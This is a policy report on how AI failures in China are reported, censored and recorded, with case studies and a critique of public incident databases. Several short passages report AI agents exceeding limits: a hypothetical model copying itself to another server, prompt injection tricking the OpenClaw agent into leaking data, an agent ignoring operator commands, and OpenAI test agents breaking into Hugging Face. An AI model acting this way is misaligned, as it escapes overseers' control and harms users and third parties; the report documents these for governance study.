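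Wei and Heim are right that a mandate exists, but readers could easily think it is broader than it is. The later paper's flat denial goes too far, particularly on voluntary reporting, because TC260 had been telling companies, through its guide, to notify regulators since September 2025.

### Fitting frontier AI into the four-phase system

The guide applies a framework that China already uses for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

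1. Prevention and preparedness, such as safety rules, plans and drills
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction, including learning from what happened

Incident reports matter most in the second phase, when they can warn of a larger failure, and in the fourth, when investigators need to know the cause. China's leaders brought AI into this system in 2025. The national emergency plan issued that February lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

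Zhang and colleagues think the first two phases need more work for the most capable models. They propose that China require developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities, commits to testing for them, and sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The government could approve a public AI service only if the developer has such a policy and the model passes the tests.

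Suppose a laboratory test shows that a model can copy itself to another server without help. Nothing has been damaged, so the cybersecurity measures do not apply. A frontier safety policy that named this ability would require the developer to tighten its security or hold back the model, and could also require it to tell the government. Chinese law would then cover some AI hazards the way the vulnerability rules cover unexploited software flaws.

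A February 2024 draft of TC260's security standard provides a precedent. It told providers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues also want developers to share information about threats with one another and to investigate failures without seeking to punish anyone. Their proposals for the response phase include reports to regulators "and/or the public", so a state could adopt the plan without informing the public.

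The main weakness is that a developer tests its own model and decides whether it has reached the threshold. Zhang and colleagues accept that this could lead to underreporting, and that thresholds work poorly for dangers nobody foresaw. Companies have also broken voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues found that none had, though several other signatories had not either.

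ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who helped draft a proposed AI law. It describes China's frontier AI regulation as currently relying mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", with no requirement for regular adversarial testing.

### New laws and official statements

China added an article on AI, Article 20, to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new binding duties for developers, though it does give regulators a clearer basis for writing some.

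Chinese regulators have so far mostly preferred guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC relying on TC260's yearly updates to a safety framework rather than rushing to issue further binding rules. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control as a principle. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and covers AI agents and open-source models. That month the newsletter AI Safety in China also reported that the CAC had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI's use in biology.

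Enforcement has concentrated on the labelling of AI-generated content rather than on incident reporting. Mills reports that the CAC penalised apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for breaking labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also identifies labelling as a main reason for tougher enforcement. Companies will probably put most of their effort into the duties that regulators check, and a missing label is much easier to spot than a missing incident report.

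A general AI law may change this. By April 2026, three groups of Chinese scholars had published proposals. The latest, from Nanjing University, was a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. Two articles in state media that month argued that it was too early for a unified law. In early November, officials announced plans for AI legislation and for safety standards that run from development to deployment (AiSeek, *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*, 2026), but gave no timetable. If the standards include a duty to report failures during development, they could cover the laboratory failures that current rules miss.

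China is also promoting its approach abroad. In August 2026 its industry ministry submitted a revised draft on managing generative AI security incidents to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management*, 2026). ITU standards are voluntary, but governments without their own rules often copy them.

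### Duties in other states that control information

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. This is probably the closest thing to a general AI incident duty in a one-party state. If so, the list in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* omits Vietnam as well as China. It is too early to tell whether companies comply or whether the government will share what it learns.

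The evidence for other states is thinner. Kazakhstan passed an AI law in late 2025, while the Gulf states were still relying mainly on ethical guidelines and data protection laws. The same list includes none of these states, but it also omits China, so their absence is only weak evidence that they have no duty to report AI incidents. Russia requires companies to tell the authorities about leaks of personal data and about cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. A company there could therefore have to report a chatbot that leaked personal data, even without a law on AI, but probably not one that gave dangerous advice.

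### Protection for people who report

An engineer in China who knows that an employer is hiding a leak can report it without going through the employer. The CAC's measures encourage individuals to report major cybersecurity incidents and provide a hotline (12387), a website and an e-mail address for doing so. But the measures neither guarantee that the engineer's name will be kept secret nor forbid the employer to retaliate.

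Other laws offer partial protection:

- The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security. Departments that receive such reports must keep the informant's identity confidential and protect the informant's lawful rights. This binds officials and does little to stop an employer that guesses who called.
- The Work Safety Law forbids employers to cut the pay of workers or dismiss them for reporting problems with workplace safety. It might protect someone who reported that an AI-controlled crane had nearly hit a colleague, but probably not someone who reported a leaking chatbot.
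- General labour law requires a legal ground for dismissal. A worker who proves unlawful dismissal can seek reinstatement or double severance pay, though the company may argue that the worker broke a confidentiality agreement.

In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, also called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hazards. This was an instruction to regulators, and the AI rules described here do not make it a right that an engineer could enforce in court.

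An engineer who helped cause the failure is in a worse position. The CAC's measures extend leniency to responsible individuals, but only if the company took precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. If the company hid the leak, the engineer who revealed it has no clear claim to leniency.

Going to the press is even riskier. The employer could sue over trade secrets, and the Cybersecurity Law requires people who publish information about vulnerabilities or attacks to follow state rules. If officials classify the material as a state secret, publishing it can be a crime. If a call to the hotline produces no action, an engineer has no obviously safe way to warn the other companies using the same model.

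## AI failures in China that did or did not become public

Chinese rules don't require companies to disclose their failures publicly, so the public usually hears of one only if an official, a journalist, an outside researcher or a victim reveals it and censors allow the news to circulate. The cases below range from a foreign program that Beijing had little reason to protect to systems that the police use.

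### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a computer for its owner. An Austrian programmer developed it, and anyone may download and change the code. Early in 2026 it became a craze in China, where users call it the "lobster" after its logo. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes people queuing to get it onto their laptops.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned on 5 February of "relatively high security risks" in some versions, according to AI Safety in China. The ministry had found people running the program with inadequate security settings, as StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reports. On 10 March the national computer emergency team called the default settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026). It warned that attackers could take full control of the program. Caixin's *Business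 Brief (March 11)* (2026) says the team cited existing cases of three kinds:

- prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page tricks the agent into leaking data
- operating errors, as when the agent misreads what its user wants
- malicious plug-ins

The next day the ministry's database published a list of dos and don'ts, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. The recommendations included installing official updates and giving the agent no more access than it needs. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "safe lobster farming manual", which drew over a million views on the social network RedNote. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times.

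These agencies were warning about software that other parts of the government were paying people to use. On 9 March, a high-tech zone in Wuxi released 12 draft measures to promote it, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The Wuxi Municipal People's Government (2026) lists a living subsidy of up to 120,000 yuan for first-time entrepreneurs in the zone's OpenClaw community. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered free installation. A national supercomputing network was also giving each user 10 million free tokens (units of text that a model processes) that week.

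Besides the public warnings, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received private notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, some of whom said that several organisations also had to tell their superiors about copies they had already installed. If they complied, officials gained some idea of how widely the program had been installed within the state, which the public warnings did not provide.

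Guidance and draft standards came within weeks. The emergency team wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide covering installation through removal. Researchers from a state-backed institute and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and released a patch. It isn't clear how many users followed the advice.

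This is the best example of an open warning about AI in China, but it was an easy case. The developer was foreign, and because the code was public, researchers anywhere could find and publish its flaws. If the Chinese government had said nothing, it would have left Chinese users exposed without keeping the flaws secret.

The warnings also covered how OpenClaw could fail in much more detail than how it had failed. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*, a state centre's notice to factories, warned of a risk that the agent would ignore an operator's commands and stop a production line. The OECD monitor's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* is inconsistent about whether harm had occurred. Its summary describes data leaks and fraud that had already happened, but the explanation beneath it classifies the matter as a hazard because "no specific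 harm has yet been reported".

### Qihoo 360's leaked key

Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, launched a one-click installer for OpenClaw on 14 March. The installer contained a private key, the secret a website uses to prove its identity. Anyone who copied the key could impersonate the product's servers and intercept traffic to them. CyberInsider credits the discovery to the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who posted about it two days after the launch.

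Outsiders could check this claim without the company's help. According to the developer Vonng, the key was stored unencrypted in a folder called "credentials". DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed by calculation that the key matched the product's certificate, the public document that browsers check it against. When TechSpot covered the leak, the company had made no statement and the certificate still appeared valid. These early reports don't show when Qihoo 360 replaced it.

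This was a packaging mistake in an AI product, and no model misbehaved. But it shows that a Chinese firm's failure can become public within days when the evidence is in a file anyone can download. Outsiders have no such file to inspect when a chatbot runs only on its developer's servers.

### Two crashes with driver assistance, a year apart

On 26 April 2024 an Aito M7 Plus, an electric car with assisted driving, hit the back of a road maintenance vehicle on a highway in Shanxi province. A woman who said that her husband, brother and son had died posted videos online and pleaded for an investigation. All her posts soon disappeared, and she said she would not discuss the crash further, according to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024). A Chinese business outlet's long investigation of assisted driving also disappeared.

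State media ignored the crash for nine days, then carried a statement in which Aito denied responsibility. The company said its automatic braking worked at speeds up to 85 km/h and that the car had been going about 114 km/h. Owners who relied on the braking on highways needed to know about that limit. The government had published no statistics on such accidents, and no ministry was directly responsible for the technology's safety. The Star's *China is testing more driverless cars than any other country* (2024) says censors were limiting discussion of crashes to restrain public fears.

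News of a similar accident spread freely the following year. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. *Xiaomi's fatal electric car accident sparks online discussions* (Xu, 2025) sets out the timeline that Xiaomi published three days after the crash. The car was travelling at 116 km/h under assisted driving when it reached a section closed for roadworks. It detected the obstacles, gave a warning and began to brake. A second later the driver took over, and the car struck the barrier at about 97 km/h.

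One victim's family replied that the driver had about two seconds between taking control and the collision, too little time to react. At those speeds a car covers roughly 60 metres in that time. The driver's mother said that Xiaomi could not explain why the door would not open or why the car had burned, and that the company had never contacted her. Xiaomi answered that it could not analyse the door because it had not had access to the car.

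Chinese newspapers printed much of the criticism of Xiaomi after a fatal SU7 crash. China Daily quoted a father who told the company, "We need a more detailed explanation." *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025), in the business outlet Yicai, questioned the maturity of Xiaomi's driving software. Censors may have removed other posts about the crash, but the main criticisms stayed in print.

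Regulators then acted on several fronts:

- In April the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of car companies and told them to stop overstating what their systems could do, according to Caixin's *State Reins In Autonomous Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025).
- In July state television reported tests of 36 models. Slightly fewer than half could avoid a crash on meeting trucks near roadworks at night.
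- On 17 September the ministry published draft mandatory safety standards, as Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver Assistance Safety Risks* (2025) records.
- On 19 September Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars for a software update. The regulator said their assisted driving handled some "extreme and special scenarios" badly, according to Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*.
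- In December the ministry approved only two of nine carmakers' plans for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and confined those cars to a few stretches of highway.

The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) attributes the new caution to the Anhui crash and public discussion of it. The timing supports this, although regulators may have had private reports of other accidents. The recall is solid evidence of correction, because a software update can reach every affected car. But the authorities do not appear to have published an investigation of the crash, so outsiders can't judge whether the update would have saved the three students. Other carmakers also can't check their own software for the same fault without those findings.

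It is unclear why censors treated the two crashes so differently. Both were deadly collisions with an obstacle during roadworks or maintenance, and both involved a Chinese company and a technology the government supported. Xiaomi was much better known and quickly published its own account, which gave newspapers something official to report. News may also have spread too fast for censors to contain. The subject's political sensitivity can't fully explain the difference, because it had hardly changed in 11 months.

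The mother's question about the door took longer to settle. In October 2025, another Xiaomi driver died in Chengdu after a collision at 167 km/h. City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026), citing a forensic document obtained by Caixin, reports that investigators concluded the fire had killed the driver. Caixin's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) reports that the impact had cut off the battery that powered the outside door handles.

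In August 2026 nine carmakers recalled about 4.3 million vehicles, including about 390,000 Xiaomis, because their doors might be hard to open in an emergency. Li and Park report in *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* that China will also ban concealed handles from 2027. AI did not cause the door problem, and passers-by could see that a door would not open, whereas only the company's data could show what the driving software had done.

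### Robotaxi failures

On 6 December 2025 a driverless taxi belonging to Hello, a bike-sharing company, ran over two pedestrians at a crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. The company had begun its trial there only weeks earlier, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*. Video of police and bystanders lifting the car off a trapped person circulated online. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) cites an industry insider who said it might be China's first known robotaxi accident to cause serious injury. Earlier ones may not have become public, given what happened to news of the Aito crash.

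On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the search company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" in a statement early the next day, according to Reuters (2026). They reported no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting the stalled cars.

Baidu was slower to comment. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when a reporter called, the company's customer service said it knew of no widespread fault and needed a vehicle number to look into the matter. The exchange shows how a large failure can look like separate small complaints to the staff who receive them.

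Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that by late April the government had suspended new robotaxi licences, called for a review and stopped companies from adding vehicles to their fleets. These measures limited the harm another outage could do but did not repair the software. The police statement contained no technical detail that would help other operators avoid the same fault.

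### When police punish false reports

Some claims about AI failures are made up. On 18 August 2026 the police ministry publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes two people who used AI to make fake videos of car crashes, and a man in Yangzhou who lied that a self-driving vehicle had hit a sanitation worker. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

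Companies have good reason to want to stop people who make false claims about their products. Notebookcheck reports that two users faked crash tests to make Xiaomi's cars look unsafe, and that some drivers have blamed assisted driving to excuse drunk or dangerous driving. In June, the authorities in Xi'an broke up a larger operation that involved three content agencies. False claims also damage incident reporting, because investigators waste time on them and people become less willing to believe real victims.

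In November the ministry publicised ten more cases, this time of rumours made with AI. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes six of them, including videos of a glass bridge collapsing and a factory making toxic rice. None of the six involved a claim that an AI product had failed, so the campaign is little evidence of how police treat people who report AI incidents.

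The August cases are more relevant because an honest witness may be unable to prove a true claim. Suppose 100 people post that a self-driving car has hit someone or lurched forward by itself. Eighty are right, but only 30 of those have a video or another witness. If the police punished everyone who lacked proof, they would punish 50 honest people along with the 20 who were mistaken or lying. Nothing in the published cases suggests that the police go this far, and in all the August cases that Xinhua describes, the police say the claims were false.

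But people who read about the penalties may not trust the police to make that distinction. The company usually holds the driving data, so a witness who contradicts it needs the company's own records to be proved right. People may also remember Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for a warning that proved correct. A witness with any doubt might reasonably stay silent, and nobody can measure how often that happens.

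Some drivers still report failures publicly. In November 2026 the owner of a Xiaomi YU7 in Luzhou posted a video saying the car had stopped at a red light under assisted driving, then shot forward and hit a Nissan beside it. A motoring account on the Sina portal repeated the complaint in *小米YU7辅助驾驶等红灯时突然窜出撞上日产轿车* (里程表日记, 2026). The owner gave the software version, had uploaded the driving log and was waiting for Xiaomi's reply. The claim remains unverified, but it contains enough detail for the company or a regulator to check.

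A fairer rule would punish people only for claims they knew to be false or had made up. It would work better if owners automatically received a copy of the log after a crash.

### Failures that are political in themselves

When a chatbot produces banned political content, users can hardly document the failure publicly without repeating it, because the evidence is the answer itself and posting a screenshot publishes the banned text. This problem is unusual, since a user can describe a car crash, for example, without causing another one.

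Some failures have still become public. In 2017 Tencent took two chatbots offline after users shared screenshots from its QQ messaging service. One bot had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and the other had said its dream was to go to America. In 2024 a parent filmed a Qihoo 360 children's watch giving an insulting answer about the intelligence of Chinese people. The company's founder apologised and said the watch had taken the answer from websites. The complaint was patriotic, which probably made it safer to post.

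The authorities may know more about these failures than about medical errors, because providers must report illegal output. Companies also have a strong commercial motive to prevent a repeat. It is unclear how many reports the regulator receives or whether it passes any lessons to other developers.

In 2018 a camera system in Ningbo identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large appliance maker, as a jaywalker after photographing her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. The traffic police admitted the mistake and promised to improve the system. The admission did them little harm because the victim was prominent and the error was funny.

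The most serious evidence comes from leaked documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. They describe a data system that police in Xinjiang used to pick out "suspicious" people. In one week of June 2017, the system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent over 15,000 of them to detention camps, which the Chinese government called vocational training centres.

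The detentions may not have resulted from a malfunction, though the human rights violations would make them an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Police who regard the detentions as a success have no reason to record them as a failure, even with better reporting channels. The leaked documents are old and don't show how often such systems pick out the wrong person today.

### Comparing the cases

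Political sensitivity clearly distinguishes the cases at either extreme. Central agencies publicised flaws in a foreign program, while knowledge of the Xinjiang system depended on leaks. For the cases in between, it mattered more whether people outside the company could see the failure. Qihoo 360 had sent the key to its customers, and anyone nearby could see the 100 cars standing in the road.

Correction is harder to compare, because this list, like those of earlier accidents, leaves out faults that companies fixed quietly.

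| Case | Who was to blame | Who published | What was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, 2026 | A foreign program's weak defaults, and users who kept them | Central agencies, state media | Guidance, a draft standard, at least one patch |
| Qihoo 360's key, 2026 | Qihoo 360 | Outside researchers | Unclear |
| Aito crash, 2024 | Disputed, with Aito denying responsibility | A relative and a news outlet, whose accounts vanished, then state media | Unclear |
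| Xiaomi SU7 crash, 2025 | Disputed between Xiaomi and the families | Families, Xiaomi, the press | Software recall, limits on marketing, draft standards |
| Hello robotaxi, 2025 | Unclear | Bystanders, the press | Unclear |
| Baidu robotaxis, 2026 | Baidu's system, according to police | Police, passengers, the press | New licences suspended, repair unclear |
| Tencent's chatbots, 2017 | The chatbots' providers | Users | Both taken offline |
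| Policing system in Xinjiang, 2017 | The authorities | Foreign media, from leaks | Unclear |

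## What public AI incident databases can and cannot see

People who want to know how often AI fails mostly turn to three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies". *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that all three consist of incidents reported in public news media, so press censorship affects them all. But a country can also have few entries because its people use little AI, or because nobody at the databases reads its newspapers.

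### How the databases collect entries

The AIID depends on people sending in articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software. Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident and group reports of the same event. The database had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026.

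The OECD monitor relies on software. The company Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and label each with a country and a type of harm. The OECD warns that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to create a separate entry. The monitor had about 18,935 entries in November 2026.

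AIAAIC's editors also review public submissions, but they accept a wider range of subjects, including job losses and misleading marketing. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024.

These methods produce very different counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A single entry can also represent one victim or thousands. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. Editors could reasonably record the scandal as one incident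 or as one for each family.

### Six filters between a failure and an entry

*A pragmatic classification framework* describes six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

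The losses from each filter compound. Suppose AI causes 10,000 incidents in each of two countries, and each filter lets through a smaller share in country B. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Filter | Share passing in A | Incidents left in A | Share passing in B | Incidents left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attribution to AI | 60% | 3,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
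| Recording | 80% | 2,400 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 1,200 | 10% | 120 |
| Capture by the database | 50% | 600 | 25% | 30 |
| Within scope | 90% | 540 | 80% | 24 |

Country A has more than 22 times as many entries as country B, although both had the same number of incidents. Censorship most directly affects disclosure. If B ended censorship and half of its records became public, as in A, B would have 120 entries, still less than a quarter of A's total. Ending censorship might also improve the other shares, for example if companies became less afraid to keep records. But B would still have fewer entries than A as long as the databases' contributors didn't read its language.

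The filters also affect which kinds of failure the databases record. A chatbot that shocks an English-speaking user is likely to be included, because the user can post a screenshot and reporters will understand it. The framework's example of an incident unlikely to be included is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Many people lose a little, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

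### Where the entries come from

The most useful country breakdown is from 5 May 2024. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, list the countries most often attached to AIAAIC's 905 incidents at that date:

| Country | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% |
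| Canada | 18 | 2.0% |

China had fewer entries than Britain, which has about a twentieth of its population. But a large country can have a low count for reasons other than censorship. India had fewer than half as many entries as China, despite having a similar population, a freer press and many English-language newspapers. Lower use of AI in India may partly explain the difference.

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of incident reports by language, but the databases' news sources give some idea. Agarwal and Nene found that the eight outlets with the most reports in the AIID were all American or British, apart from the news agency Reuters. *The Guardian* had the most, with 143 reports. Before November 2024, the OECD monitor drew on English-language articles, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*.

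A country's incident count can change because one editor looks at it more closely. From May to July 2026, the AIID added 148 entries. At least 15 concerned Kosovo, which has under two million people, while two described events in China. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of fake election videos led to a closer look at Kosovo's local news, and then to a search for earlier incidents that foreign media had missed. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

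A similar search in Chinese would find plenty of material. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a project at a Beijing university, describes a new incident dataset whose sources include 2.98 million negative news articles about AI from a Chinese commercial supplier, dated October 2023 to December 2025, and 340,000 trending topics from Weibo, Douyin and other platforms. Many of the articles may repeat one another, discuss AI in general or cover failures in other countries, so the total is a poor guide to how many incidents happened in China. But it does show that Chinese media publish a lot of bad news about AI that the English-language databases have barely covered.

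### What the Chinese entries describe

From February to July 2026 the AIID added 257 entries. Five of them, listed in Atherton's roundups, concern events in China:

- Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot insulted a user who had asked for help with computer code.
- An AI coding tool, Kiro, was reportedly involved in a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in mainland China.
- Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan.
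- A Hello robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou.
- A humanoid robot kicked a boy at a public demonstration in Xinjiang.

All five are malfunctions or accidents, and none involves surveillance. In at least four, people outside the company witnessed what happened. Another entry from these months describes robot vacuum cleaners from the Chinese company DJI that reportedly exposed camera and microphone data from people's homes. When a Chinese company exports a product, foreign customers and journalists can report faults that may also affect users in China.

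The OECD monitor's Chinese entries include more about the state. OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* covers the monitoring of ethnic minorities, predictive policing and the use of AI in courts. It lists seven articles from December 2025, all from outlets outside China. Some report an Australian think tank's findings. The monitor counts all this as one incident, however many people it affected.

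Other entries are based on warnings. A November 2026 entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* concerns China's automated ports, which Western officials consider a security risk, but it records no actual harm. In September, the monitor added an entry based on a speech by China's state security minister about AI and national security. Its entry on OpenClaw followed public warnings by Chinese agencies.

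Nobody appears to have counted all the Chinese entries by source. These nine are too few to replace such a count, but they fit the pattern of the cases in the previous section.

### Correcting for what is missing

The same framework includes three ways to draw conclusions from incomplete records. One is to estimate exposure separately from harm. The test case was how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when users sought support. Matching entries in the AIID rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which looks like a sharp deterioration.

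They then estimated the real numbers from surveys, web traffic and figures that OpenAI had published.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

More conversations went badly in 2025, although any given conversation was less likely to do so. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also rely on OpenAI's disclosure of what share of its users showed signs of suicidal intent and how often its models responded well. A similar estimate for China would require a Chinese company to publish the same kind of figures.

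Another remedy is to compare trends instead of totals. If a database misses the same proportion of incidents every year, the growth rate it shows will still be right. In the example above, if real incidents in country B doubled to 20,000, the database would record 48 instead of 24.

This stops working when censorship changes. If incidents in B doubled while tighter controls halved the share disclosed, from 10% to 5%, the database would still show 24 entries. If the government instead relaxed its controls and let 20% through, the number of entries would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same, and the country would appear to have a growing AI safety problem.

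Media attention distorts incident trends even without censorship. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that journalists report more incidents when AI is in fashion and fewer once such failures become routine, and says the second effect is probably much larger. The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by also showing incidents as a percentage of all AI news, and by that measure they have fallen. But censors who removed stories about failures and left those about new products would also lower the percentage.

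The third remedy is to give no answer, which the framework recommends when the highest plausible estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, or when experts cannot agree on a range. If specialists thought that a type of medical AI had harmed between 20 and 5,000 Chinese patients, the right conclusion would be that the number is unknown. For many kinds of harm in China, public records probably don't support a better answer, and saying so is better than treating a low count as a sign of safety.

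### What companies admit where the press is free

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose their material risks in public filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these filings with incidents in the three databases. It matched 1,901 incidents to the companies that provided or deployed the AI system, then checked whether each company had mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

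The company had done neither for 950 incidents (50%). Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (under 2%) in their filings.

"Undisclosed" here means missing from the filings. All 1,901 incidents were already public because the databases had recorded them. The test was generous to companies, since a general warning about the type of risk counted as disclosure. By this test, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed an incident in which a chatbot told a student to die, but not one in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

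Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Investors care about system failures because they can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, whereas harm spread across society rarely costs the company money.

The share of AI incidents whose risk type never appeared in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies mostly added general warnings. Of the 845 incidents whose risk type they disclosed both before and after the incident, 746 led to no change in the wording or only a vague one.

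Companies also disclose little outside their filings. The AIID began recording official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents had received one.

American companies' silence therefore looks much like Chinese companies' silence. But in the United States, victims, journalists, researchers and courts can usually speak without the government's permission, and most of the 1,901 incidents are known only because they did.

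There is some evidence that compulsory publication reduces harm. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Who sees the official reports

Europe and some American states now require certain AI companies to report serious failures, but mostly to officials.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What the public sees |
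|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
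| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU reports also go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that no one has a mandate to combine them. A fault that appeared once in each of ten countries might therefore look like ten unrelated problems.

These Western laws set looser deadlines than China's. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while most Chinese network operators have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. China's rules compare quite well on speed and on who receives the report. But none of the Western laws makes the official report the only lawful account, so a journalist can publish a story about the same failure without waiting for the regulator.

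McGregor thinks governments avoid collecting AI incident reports more widely because a record of harm helps people sue powerful companies. McGregor suggests that governments start with data on security flaws, which are less contentious. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

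A recent American case shows how much can still become public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot" and that California sued the company on 16 November.

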